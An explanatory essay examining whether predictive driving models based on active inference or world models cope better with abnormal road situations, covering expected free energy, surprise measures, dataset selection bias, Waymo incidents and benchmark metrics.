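# Testing whether predictive driving models cope better with unexpected road situations

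## Predictive driving models and the claim made for them

A predictive driving model is a computer model that forecasts how a traffic scene will develop and uses the forecast to choose, explain or assess driving actions. Some of these models are based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent perceives and acts to keep its observations close to those it expects and prefers. Others use a world model, a neural network that learns from recorded driving to generate the future of a scene, often as video, given a candidate action. Supporters of both approaches broadly claim that a model that can anticipate events will cope better than its rivals when something abnormal happens on the road.

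Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, illustrate their model with an oncoming car that drifts across the centre line of a two-lane road into the driver's lane. At first the model predicts, with high certainty, that both cars will keep to their lanes and pass. Once the other car crosses the line, many of the predicted futures end in a collision. The predictions also become more varied, because a driver who has broken one traffic norm can no longer be relied on to follow the others. The model then searches for a plan with a better predicted outcome, finds a swerve, and carries it out. In principle, nobody has to write a rule for this encounter or train the model on a recording of it, though Schumann and colleagues did specify the norms that the model expects other drivers to follow in each scenario.

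### Three uses of prediction

Predictive models do quite different jobs, and evidence that a model does one of them well is weak evidence about the others.

Some models are meant to reproduce human drivers, including how late they brake. Researchers have used active inference in this way for car-following, lane-keeping, collision avoidance and encounters at intersections, according to *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026). The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) uses such a model, ReD (for "Reference Driver"), as a benchmark to compare how well its own software avoids crashes with how well a careful and competent person would in the same conflict. ReD does not drive any cars. Reproducing people accurately can make a model a worse driver. For example, the model of Schumann and colleagues fails to notice slow changes in the apparent size of a distant car and needs 0.2 seconds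 to move a foot between pedals, because people have these limits.

Other models drive the car. The planner in *SAFER* (2026) chooses among futures that a world model predicts, and *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) applies active inference to pedestrians hidden from view. The claim that predictive models cope better with unexpected situations applies mainly to models like these.

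Some world models generate scenes for other software to drive in. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a simulator, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that can produce events too rare to film often, such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. These simulators share some technology with planners. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, covers both GAIA-1, which treats driving as one sequence of video, text and action symbols, and DriveWorld-VLA, whose planner reads the world model's internal state directly and skips the compute-heavy step of generating images. However, a simulator's ability to generate a realistic rare event is not evidence that a planner would respond to it sensibly.

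### How an active inference agent chooses

*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives the most fully worked-out account for driving. Its agent repeats a cycle every 0.2 seconds.

It starts from an internal model, the agent's own probabilistic account of how the world behaves. One part gives the probability that the world moves from state s to a new state when the agent takes an action. Another part, P(o | s), gives the probability of observing o in state s. The distinction between states and observations matters because states can be hidden. For example, a pedestrian behind a parked bus is part of the world's state even though the agent can't see them.

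The agent then updates its belief Q(s), which assigns a probability to each possible state. It uses Bayes' rule, or an approximation to it, to shift the belief toward the states that made each new observation likely. Engström and colleagues represent the belief as a set of weighted "particles", each a complete guess about the scene. If guesses that include a pedestrian carry a fifth of the total weight, the agent puts the probability of a pedestrian at 20%.

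The agent then samples a batch of candidate plans, where a plan π is a sequence of actions covering the next four seconds. It runs each plan forward through the internal model, keeps the few that score best, samples new plans close to those, and repeats. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan before starting the cycle again.

What makes the procedure active inference is the score. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G:

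G(π) = − E[ log P(o) ] − E[ D( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) ) ]

Here o and s stand for the observations and states over the four seconds ahead, and E is an average over those that the internal model predicts under plan π. P(o) has the form of a probability distribution over observations, but it encodes preferences by giving high probability to the observations the agent wants. For instance, Engström and colleagues give their agent a preferred speed of 10 metres per second, expressed as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A narrower curve would mean a stronger preference. Q(s | π) is the agent's belief about future states before it makes an observation, and Q(s | o, π) is its belief afterwards. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the observation changes the belief, and it is zero when the belief stays the same.

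The average of log P(o) is the plan's pragmatic value, its expected log preference. The average of D is its epistemic value, the information that the agent expects to gain. Expected free energy, G, is the negative of their sum, so the agent minimises G by finding plans that lead to preferred observations, informative ones, or both. A plan has high epistemic value when it could lead to many different observations and each state would produce a clear one, so looking into the dark has little epistemic value.

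Not all active inference agents use this exact calculation. The version in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) also counts information about the parameters of the internal model, which draws the agent toward places where its model is uncertain. Some agents described as active inference do not plan with expected free energy at all.

### Braking or continuing

In an example with invented numbers, the oncoming car will either return to its lane or come right across. The internal model at first assigns crossing a probability of 0.001. Then the car's wheels pass over the line. The model assigns that observation a probability of 0.5 if the car is coming across and 0.002 if it is about to return. Multiplying each by its prior probability gives 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005 for crossing and 0.999 × 0.002 ≈ 0.002 for returning. By Bayes' rule, the probability of crossing rises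 to 0.0005 / 0.0025 = 0.20.

The agent compares two plans. Braking turns a would-be collision into a near miss.

| Possible observation | Preference P(o) | log P(o) | Probability if continuing | Probability if braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road at full speed | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Clear road, slowed down | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Near miss, slowed down | 0.0499 | −3.00 | 0 | 0.2 |
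| Collision | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.2 | 0 |

The pragmatic value of continuing is 0.8 × (−0.36) + 0.2 × (−9.21) = −2.13. For braking it is 0.8 × (−1.39) + 0.2 × (−3.00) = −1.71. The epistemic value is the same for both plans, because the outcome of either would reveal what the other car was doing. This value equals the uncertainty in the current belief, −0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 = 0.50. So G is 2.13 − 0.50 = 1.63 for continuing and 1.71 − 0.50 = 1.21 for braking, and the agent brakes because that plan has the lower G.

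Continuing gets the maximum score for information here because a crash is very informative, so the aversion to crashing has to come entirely from the preferences. Schumann and colleagues likewise expect pragmatic value to matter most in collision avoidance, where a driver can do little to reduce the uncertainty.

If the internal model starts with a probability of 0.0001 for crossing instead of 0.001, the same observation of the wheels raises it only to 0.024. G is then 0.46 for continuing and 1.31 for braking, so the agent drives on. With these preferences, the agent switches to braking at a probability of about 0.14. If the starting probability is exactly zero, no observation can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies by the starting probability.

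Engström and colleagues simulated a car approaching a large object, such as a stopped bus, at 10 metres per second. The car's internal model gave a 20% chance that a pedestrian was behind the object and would step out. The car slowed, then sped up once it could see that nobody was there. When the researchers let it move sideways, it also edged to the left, so it could see behind the object after about two seconds instead of three and regained speed sooner. It moved sideways because the expected epistemic value of a better view outweighed the small loss of pragmatic value from leaving the centre of the lane. When the researchers set the believed chance of a pedestrian to zero, while assuming that the true chance was still 20%, the car passed the object at close to full speed without trying to see behind it.

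The same formula gave plausible results for a driver texting on a phone. While the driver looks away from the road, uncertainty about the car's position in the lane grows until looking back is worth more than continuing to text. The model drove more slowly when distracted than when undistracted, wandered more within its lane and made more large steering corrections. Studies of human drivers report the same effects. Narrowing the lane from 3 to 2.5 metres made the model's glances away from the road shorter and more frequent.

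This is good evidence that caution can emerge from a single objective, but it is not yet evidence about emergencies. No pedestrian stepped out in any of the runs past the bus, and Engström and colleagues set the parameters by hand and did not compare the model with a rival.

### The rivals

Some other driving software uses rule-based control, in which engineers write down what the car should do. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes early systems that relied on detailed maps, lane graphs and hand-made constraints, which supported structured reasoning but generalised poorly beyond the domain their designers had in mind.

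Imitation learning trains a network to copy recorded human driving. Its known weakness is that the copy is never perfect. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that once the network strays from what the human did, it may enter states that are rare in its training data and make more mistakes there, until it leaves the road or hits something. An oncoming car in one's own lane is a rare state even if the network has made no mistake.

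Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, using a reward. The software gets practice at recovering from its own mistakes, but only in situations that the training environment contains. Engström and colleagues note that pragmatic value in active inference corresponds roughly to reward. However, a simple "model-free" learner relies on habits formed in training, while an active inference agent works out its plan as the situation arises.

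Model predictive control is the control method closest to active inference. The controller simulates candidate action sequences over a short horizon, applies the first action of the best one, and starts again. Active inference follows the same cycle, and Engström and colleagues describe their own planner as model predictive control. Unlike standard controllers, their planner starts from a belief about the state instead of a known state, and it includes epistemic value when scoring sequences. De Vries (2026) argues more broadly in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* that one computational process could replace the separate subsystems engineers now build for perception, learning, planning and control, but states explicitly that the paper presents no benchmark comparisons.

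What a test can show therefore depends on the model used for comparison. If an active inference model beats an imitation learner, the result might show only that planning ahead is useful, which few people doubt. Finding out what active inference adds would require comparing it with another planner that has the same internal model.

### Why prediction might help, and why it might fail

Prediction is meant to help because dangerous encounters are rare in recordings of human driving, so a model that learns only from recordings has few examples of them. An internal model can fill the gap with general knowledge of how cars move. If that knowledge is reasonably good, the sampled futures will include a car crossing the centre line, since this is physically possible, even if no recording shows it. For this reason, Engström and colleagues suggest that their approach may suit critical conflicts better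 than learning from data alone, and *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* makes a similar argument for world models.

Hashash, Thomas and colleagues (2026) make the strongest form of the claim in *Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents*, whose abstract reports "robust generalization to unforeseen scenarios". In their simulation, a car approaching an intersection meets pedestrians during training only when the light is red, but at test time a pedestrian crosses on green. The car follows habits formed by reinforcement learning until its surprise (how improbable an observation is under its internal model) passes a threshold, then switches to planning with expected free energy. It got through in 100% of test episodes, compared with 3% for ordinary Q-learning, a standard model-free method, and 5% for a Bayesian form of reinforcement learning.

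That is a huge margin, but the simulated world has only 64 states, combining four distances, four speeds, two colours of light, and a pedestrian who is present or absent. Sixteen of these states have both a pedestrian and a green light. The agent never visited them in training, but its internal model included them from the start. Hashash and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a scenario outside the 64 states would need other methods, which they do not address.

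The main reason for doubt is that the internal model is most likely to be wrong about abnormal cases, and prediction helps there if the model is roughly right. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it can be wrong. First, a model may be trained to predict the likely future when an unlikely one should decide the action. In an unprotected left turn, the crossing will most probably be clear, but the less probable pedestrian behind an obstacle determines whether it is safe to accelerate. The second, worse problem is that the model may not represent the hazard at all, in which case, they point out, better calibration cannot recover it. Similarly, Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that starts at zero.

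*SAFER* reports how well its world model forecasts ordinary traffic. Over random stretches of driving, its forecasts 1.6 seconds ahead were only as accurate as assuming that nothing would change, because the relevant facts rarely change in so short a time. When something did change, the forecasts were more accurate than that assumption. They were right about traffic lights in 77% of these cases, while the no-change assumption almost always failed. They were right about the vehicle ahead in 49% of cases, against 30% for the assumption, and about pedestrians in 57%, against 51%. This is evidence that the model can anticipate changes, but its advantage is much smaller for pedestrians than for traffic lights. These are also changes that occur in normal driving, and a car on the wrong side of the road is presumably harder to predict.

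### The argument to be tested

Researchers test driving models in two main ways. Open-loop tests compare the model's output with a recording of what a human driver did, while in closed-loop tests the model's actions change what happens next. Open-loop tests are inexpensive and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues warn that they often fail to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the model's own mistakes. If the recorded driver swerved away from an oncoming car and the model would have braked, the model scores lower in an open-loop test even if braking would have worked equally well. A model that reacts half a second late also never has to deal with the results, because its actions don't change the recording. Some benchmarks combine the two approaches by simulating the model's own motion while other road users keep to their recorded paths.

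Suppose a predictive model outscores its rivals in tests of either kind. To get from that result to the conclusion that predictive driving models cope better with abnormal situations, one needs five premises:

1. The tests contain situations that are abnormal in the sense claimed.
2. The measure captures what "better" should mean.
3. The difference comes from the predictive mechanism.
4. The tests are numerous and varied enough to generalise.
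5. Simulated results carry over to the road.

In the jaywalking experiment, the pedestrian who crossed on the agent's green light was certainly new to the agent, but most human drivers would call a jaywalker routine. It is not obvious whether "abnormal" should mean new to the agent or unusual to human drivers.

"Better" was judged by whether the car reached its destination without hitting anyone, and the car did so by standing still for about eight of its fourteen steps. Stopping was the right response to a pedestrian, but Hashash and colleagues motivate their work with a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when Waymo's cars met dead traffic lights, stopped in the middle of intersections and blocked them. A measure that rewards stopping would have scored those cars well.

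The third premise concerns why the winning agent did better. Unlike Q-learning, it had an internal model, a surprise detector and a planner that heavily penalised collisions, so the comparison does not show which of these mattered. A one-line rule, "slow down for any pedestrian ahead", would probably have done as well.

The experiment is weak on the fourth premise because it tests only one type of surprise at one intersection. Repeating the episode gives a more precise estimate of the success rate but doesn't broaden the test. On the fifth premise, the simulated car receives the pedestrian's presence directly from the simulation's state, whereas a real car would have to infer it from cameras and other sensors, perhaps at night.

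A richer simulator and a longer list of scenarios would fix some of this. The first and fifth premises would still be in tension, because the stranger a situation is, the fewer real recordings there are to check its simulation against.

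## What makes a road situation abnormal

The word "abnormal" can refer to at least four properties of a road situation, and a situation can have any one of them without the rest:

- A rare situation has low exposure, meaning that it seldom occurs per trip or per mile on real roads.
- A surprising situation is improbable under a stated predictive model.
- An out-of-distribution situation is unlike a given model's training data.
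- A critical situation leaves little time or space to avoid harm.

Rarity and criticality are properties of the traffic. Surprise also depends on a predictive model, and whether a scene is out-of-distribution also depends on a training set. Calling a test scene surprising therefore means little without specifying the model.

### Measuring each property

Exposure is the number of times an event happens per unit of distance or per trip. If an event happens once per million miles, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once a century. By the time Waymo published *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars had driven more than 100 million miles autonomously, so they would have met it about a hundred times.

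Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to an observation o before it occurred:

S(o) = − log P(o)

In the earlier example of the oncoming car, the agent's internal model assigned a probability of about 0.0025 to the car's wheels crossing the centre line. The surprise was therefore −log 0.0025 = 5.99, using natural logarithms. An observation with a probability of 0.9 under the model would have a surprise of 0.11.

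Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation changes the model's beliefs about the state s:

B(o) = D( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) = Σ Q(s | o) log [ Q(s | o) / Q(s) ]

Bayesian surprise is the same divergence D that appears in expected free energy, but calculated after the observation instead of averaged over possible observations in advance. The agent's belief that the car was coming across rose from 0.001 to 0.20, so the Bayesian surprise was 0.20 log(0.20/0.001) + 0.80 log(0.80/0.999) = 0.88.

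The two measures can disagree sharply when the internal model is wrong. Here is the same observation for agents that start with different beliefs:

| Starting probability of crossing | Surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.99 | 0.88 |
| 0.0001 | 6.19 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 6.21 | 0 |

The agent that rules out a crossing altogether has the highest surprise when one happens, but learns nothing from it. A tester who used that agent's Bayesian surprise to find difficult scenes would miss the hazard the agent rules out.

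A common measure of criticality is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one that has slowed to 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 20 / (15 − 5) = 2 seconds. The formula misses some dangers. When two cars travel five metres apart at the same motorway speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite, although the driver behind would have almost no room if the car in front braked.

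There is no standard formula for "out-of-distribution". One approach is to check how often a scene's features appear in the training set. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed in nuScenes, a widely used set of recordings from Boston and Singapore, is only about 60 km/h. Ordinary motorway driving is therefore out-of-distribution for a model trained only on nuScenes.

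### How the properties come apart

| Situation | Rare | Surprising | Out-of-distribution | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes hard | No | Usually, at that moment | No | Yes |
| A driver overtakes with a small gap, as planned | No | No | No | Yes, by time to collision |
| A sofa stands on the grass beside the road | Yes | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| A car overtakes at 110 km/h, for a model trained in cities | No | Not to human drivers | Yes | No |
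| A traffic signal is dark | Yes, on most days | The first one, but not the tenth | Depends on the data | Not if the car can stop in time |

Hard braking is common enough that any large training set will contain many examples, but it is still improbable at any given moment. The sofa is truly unusual but requires no response. So a benchmark that selects scenes only for rarity will include many harmless oddities, and one that selects only for a short time to collision will include a lot of routine overtaking.

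Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, propose that an event should count as a traffic conflict only if it involves both closeness and surprise. They point out that the international standard for near-crashes already contains a similar idea, since at least one party must not have planned the encounter. Requiring both would exclude the sofa, the planned overtaking and the dark signal. Excluding the dark signal is a problem if the aim is to find everything a robotaxi might handle badly.

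Unusual objects and unexpected changes in behaviour pose different problems. A sofa lying in the lane will still be there in three seconds, so the hard part is recognising it and deciding whether to stop or steer around it. When an ordinary car drifts over the centre line, everything in the scene is easy to recognise, but forecasts from a second ago are now wrong and the driver has to replace them quickly. A "dynamic" abnormal situation is one that involves this kind of change in behaviour. Forecasting other road users should help most in these situations, so a benchmark made up mainly of strange objects would be a poor test of whether predictive models cope better.

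The distinction isn't exact, because a stationary hazard can still require the car to predict its own future, such as whether its tires will lose grip in standing water.

### Surprise in recorded traffic

Dinparastdjadid and colleagues at Waymo computed surprise from recordings of real traffic. Their predictive model is a neural network trained on such recordings. It uses the road layout, the traffic lights and each road user's past motion to predict a set of likely paths. Each path has a probability, and each point along it has a bell curve showing the uncertainty in the road user's position, which widens further into the future. Combining the curves for one moment gives a probability distribution over where the road user will be.

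The researchers then compared each road user's actual position with a forecast made one second earlier. They also compared an old and a new forecast of the same future moment, which can reveal a surprising action sooner. For example, a car that has just braked hard is still close to where the old forecast predicted, but its expected position a second from now has changed a lot.

Both standard formulas gave trouble. Surprise is above zero even when the most likely thing happens. If a forecast spreads its probability evenly over 400 possible positions, each has a probability of 0.0025, and the surprise is 5.99 whatever the car does. That is as high as for the oncoming car's wheels crossing the line. The result also depends on how finely one divides the road, because halving the size of each position adds about 0.69. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues replaced the formula with one they call Residual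 Information:

R(x) = log [ max P / P(x) ]

Here max P is the probability of the most likely outcome, and P(x) is the probability of the actual outcome. The score is zero for the even forecast and still about 5.99 for the oncoming car. The size of the divisions cancels out.

Bayesian surprise can be high even when the new information wouldn't surprise anyone. For example, a driver on a highway with their turn signal on may be about to change lanes or may have forgotten to switch it off. Suppose the model gives both possibilities equal probability, then raises the probability of a lane change to 99%. The Bayesian surprise is 0.64, not far below the 0.88 for the oncoming car. An alternative measure, Antithesis, counts only outcomes that were unlikely under the old forecast and are more likely under the new one. It is zero for the lane change and 0.20 × log 200 = 1.06 for the oncoming car.

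These measures give sensible results in invented cases, but there is little real-world evidence for them. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied them to two events, a car cutting in and a car braking abruptly during a right turn. They chose these events because they already knew that another driver had needed to brake or swerve. Antithesis stayed at zero for more of the time than Bayesian surprise did, as they had hoped. Two hand-picked events can't show how often the measures would raise false alarms or miss abnormal situations over thousands of hours of driving. Forecasting 0.2 seconds ahead gave Antithesis its highest peak for the cut-in but its lowest for the braking car, so a fixed threshold could select different events under different settings.

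An event can surprise a driver without affecting what they need to do, such as a car stopping unexpectedly on a parallel road. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues left open how to filter out such events. Low surprise can also be misleading, because a model with vague expectations rarely produces high surprise scores. Since these measures score the positions of road users, an unlit traffic signal would produce no surprise unless it caused somebody to move oddly.

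Still, surprise has a big advantage over a catalogue because it can pick out an event from a huge archive of recordings even if nobody has named that kind of event.

### How two datasets select unusual scenes

nuReasoning, a dataset of 20,000 driving clips from four US cities, selects scenes by their effect on the recorded car. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, started with more than 100,000 clips from the robotaxi developer Motional. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images, watch the front camera at one frame per second and score each clip from 1 to 10. A clip scored well only if something unusual made the car change what it was doing, for example by braking, yielding or changing lanes. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and accepted 82% of them.

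This rule excludes the sofa on the grass, but it doesn't require much danger. About 81% of the final clips scored 5 or 6, a range that requires a clear response but not a near-collision. Only 0.4%, or about 80 clips, reached 9 or 10, the range for imminent collisions and highly atypical hazards. nuReasoning therefore consists mostly of scenes that called for some adjustment, so a model's high average score on it is weak evidence of how well it handles emergencies.

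Wagner and colleagues' KITScenes LongTail dataset contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-western Germany. The researchers sought out road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather. To find further categories, they used nuScenes as a reference and treated anything outside the most common 80% as unusual. Every night scene counts as unusual because about 88% of nuScenes scenes take place in daylight. Overtaking and lane changes above 100 km/h also count.

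This definition counts an ordinary drive home on a winter evening as abnormal. The method is reasonable for finding what nuScenes lacks, but it measures how far a scene is from one dataset, not how often drivers encounter it on real roads. Many of these scenes would be normal for a model trained on plenty of night driving.

Wagner and colleagues scored the models' planned paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. Epona, the only driving world model in the comparison, averaged 2.74. UniAD, a standard end-to-end driving model, averaged 3.29, and Alpamayo 2, which writes out its reasoning before it acts, averaged 5.06. Epona's low score is only weak evidence against prediction, because the researchers used publicly available versions of the models that were trained on different data, so the scenes were not equally unfamiliar to all of them.

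Huang and colleagues show more directly that "out-of-distribution" is relative. They trained one version of the same type of model on nuReasoning and another on NAVSIM, a benchmark not chosen for unusual scenes, then tested each version on both datasets. The version trained on NAVSIM scored 52.6 out of 100 on nuReasoning, compared with 65.0 for the version trained on nuReasoning. But the nuReasoning version also did worse on NAVSIM, scoring 72.7 compared with 82.0 for the NAVSIM version. It seems that ordinary traffic can be out-of-distribution for a model that has learned from unusual traffic, although Huang and colleagues caution that differences in sensors and evaluation may explain part of the gap.

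### Whose surprise selects the tests

A comparison of driving models is biased if the test scenes are chosen by how much they surprise one of those models. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 50 of 1,000 recorded scenes, mostly different ones, and a tester picks the 100 scenes that surprise A the most. A tends to fail when its forecasts are wrong, so those scenes include 40 of its failures. B's failures are unrelated to A's surprise, so the test includes about five of them by chance. A fails 40% of the test and B about 5%, although each fails on 5% of all the recorded scenes.

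Selecting scenes by an agent's own surprise can also bias the test in the agent's favor. The agent of Hashash and colleagues starts to plan only when its surprise passes a threshold. If testers used the same threshold to select scenes, the test would include only scenes in which the agent starts to plan. It would leave out those in which the agent should plan but doesn't, which are probably more dangerous.

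nuReasoning has a mild form of this problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro screened the clips and drafted many of the annotations, and it was also one of the models that Huang and colleagues tested. There is no sign that this made the test easy for it. It answered 38% of the questions about alternative actions correctly, fewer than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which managed 56%. But if Gemini failed to notice that something in a clip was unusual, the clip never reached the human experts, and no score on the remaining clips can show what difference it would have made.

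A fairer method would choose test scenes using a predictive model that isn't being tested, or pool the scenes that several different models predict poorly. Even then, models that learned from similar recordings may miss the same abnormal situations. Some test scenes should therefore come from sources that don't depend on a predictive model, such as incident reports.

### What robotaxi incidents add to the catalogue

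Waymo's robotaxis have run into several well-documented situations of this kind. These incidents show how real abnormal situations differ from the entries in a test catalogue, but they don't establish whether another type of planner would have coped better.

The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 affected about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo cars blocked intersections that day, even though they had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops. Waymo says its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. However, cars sometimes requested confirmation before proceeding, and so many did so at once that the requests backed up. The delayed answers added to the congestion.

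A test with one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have found nothing wrong. The situation was abnormal because so many signals were dark, which a scenario describing a single intersection can't capture. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each vehicle as independent.

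NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes 13 cases of Waymo cars mishandling freeway construction zones. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. In May, seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The filing attributes the problem to software that failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving.

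In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after three of them entered another active closure (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A Waymo car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Later that month, the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and with staying stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

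Construction zones appear in test catalogues and make up a large share of nuReasoning. But a catalogue can easily lack the right combination, such as a line of cones next to another hazard that the car is trying to avoid. nuReasoning's 12 named types of unusual scene form 66 possible pairs, before counting variations in road layout. Its selection rule also requires the unusual element to change the car's behaviour, so it would tend to discard the worst failures to notice a hazard, such as a recording of a car that drove into a construction zone without reacting.

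A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly to it. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it could recognise the flood.

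## What counts as better driving, and compared with whom

Researchers use "better" in at least four senses when they compare driving models. Each sense has its own typical measure, and a model that drives poorly could still score well on any one of these measures.

| Sense of "better" | Typical measure | How a poor driver could score well |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate forecasts | Distance between predicted and actual positions | By predicting what usually happens |
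| Closer resemblance to people | Distance from a human's path, or difference in braking time | By copying human delays and mistakes |
| Fewer or milder collisions | Number of collisions, impact speed | By stopping whenever anything is uncertain |
| A better balance of safety, progress and comfort | A weighted total | By doing well on whatever has the most weight |

Suppose two driving models each meet 100 oncoming cars and forecast where each car will be in two seconds. Ninety-five cars stay in their lane and five cross the centre line. A confident model always forecasts that the car will stay in its lane. Its error is 0.1 metres for each of the 95 and 3 metres for each of the five, an average of 0.245 metres. A hedging model allows for some drift, so its error is 0.4 metres for each of the 95 but only 1 metre for each of the five, an average of 0.43 metres. The confident model has the lower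 average error, but it drives into all five crossing cars, while the hedging model brakes in time. Its average is lower because the 95 forecasts that made no difference to the driving outweigh the five that did.

A reference driver that resembles people is a sensible goal, but a model trained on human driving may still not drive like a human. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes a driver model trained on 3,279 real lane changes. Under the same conditions as those lane changes, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases and kept unrealistic safety margins in the rest.

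A weighted total depends on who chooses the weights. Suppose one model collides on 2 trips in 100 and arrives on time on 95, while another collides on 1 and arrives on time on 80. The second is better only if avoiding one collision is worth 15 more late arrivals. Most people would accept that trade if the collision could injure someone, but perhaps not if it would only scrape a bumper. Publishing the separate figures lets readers apply their own weights.

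The claim that predictive models cope better with unexpected situations is mainly about collisions. Testing it requires counting collisions, not just measuring forecast accuracy, though forecast accuracy might explain why a model has fewer of them.

### Distance from a recorded path

Open-loop tests often score a planner by its average displacement error:

ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖ p(t) − h(t) ‖

Here p(t) is the planned position at time t, h(t) is where the human driver actually was, and T is the number of moments compared. The formula doesn't account for the direction of the error. If the human stopped two metres behind a parked lorry, a plan that stops four metres behind it has the same final error as one that stops with the bumper touching it. Guan and colleagues add that such errors often don't reflect progress along the route, obedience to traffic rules or comfort.

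Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, checked displacement error against human judgements of safety. Their protocol, FluidTest, uses 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, Waymo's public collection of difficult driving scenes. Annotators compare a planner's path over the next five seconds with the expert human driver's path. They judge whether the planner's path introduces any unsafe driving absent from the expert's, and answer yes, no or not sure.

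AI agents then propose threats from a list of 32, which the researchers drew from California's driver handbook. The agents check each proposal against a decision graph, a fixed series of questions about the evidence, and people review the cases the agents can't settle. The main score is the share of scenes in which the planner adds no threat.

Sun and colleagues tested three planners. Poutine builds on a model that interprets images and text, RAP is a more conventional end-to-end planner, and VMA is their own unreleased planner. They rebuilt Poutine because its developers had not released the code.

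| Planner | Average displacement error over 5 seconds | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

Of the three planners, Poutine stayed closest to the human paths but added threats most often, which shows that displacement error can rank planners in the wrong order. It doesn't show that imitating people closely is dangerous, because there were only three planners, their displacement differed little, and within a single planner's results larger errors tended to go with more threats. The 65% figure also needs careful interpretation, because the largest category of threats was low-quality driving, which affected about a third of Poutine's paths.

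WOD-E2E's own score, which uses human ratings, had similar problems. Raters score a few sample paths for each scene, and a planner's score depends largely on how close its path is to those samples. Even among the highest-scoring paths, 40% added a threat. In one scene, the planner scored a perfect 10 even though it did not give way to a cyclist, as the expert had.

#### Are existing benchmarks saturated?

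Sun and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks are saturated, with strong planners now so close to the top score, and sometimes above the reported human level, that their results barely differ. They attribute this to simulations in which other road users replay recorded paths or always seem to yield, and to scoring that covers only a few kinds of event. Under these conditions, a planner that accelerates when it should give way can still finish without a collision.

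This is a plausible criticism of NAVSIM, one of the benchmarks they discuss, but it doesn't apply to every benchmark. For example, Alpamayo 2 scored only about half the maximum on KITScenes LongTail. Threats found in WOD-E2E scenes also can't show how many failures NAVSIM's scores miss, because the two benchmarks use different scenes.

Sun and colleagues also take the overlap between planners' failures as a sign that FluidTest finds scenes that are hard for planners in general. Poutine's and RAP's failures overlapped by 73% under FluidTest, whereas the failures of five planners on NAVSIM overlapped by only 17% to 44%. However, Poutine and RAP both failed more than half of the FluidTest scenes, so their failures would overlap a lot by chance. If Poutine had failed 65% of the scenes at random, it would still have failed about 65% of those that RAP failed.

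FluidTest has two further drawbacks as a test of predictive models. The researchers left out scenes where the future was obviously uncertain, because a planned path is hard to judge when several futures are possible, but good forecasting should help most in those scenes. The protocol also treats the expert's driving as the standard, so a planner gets no credit for avoiding a risk that the expert took.

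The judgements seem reasonably consistent, at least among people with the right training. Three of the researchers agreed on 79% of the scenes. Two annotators from outside the project had less training and were less consistent.

### False alarms and impact speed

A model can avoid almost any hazard by braking at the slightest sign of trouble. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters a car in the next lane drifts toward the line, and in ten of them it then cuts in. A model that brakes every time misses none of the ten hazards but has 990 false alarms, and each time the driver behind might hit the car. A model that brakes only on clearer evidence misses one hazard and has 20 false alarms. A test containing only the ten cut-ins would rank the first model higher, because it would leave out every encounter where braking was unnecessary.

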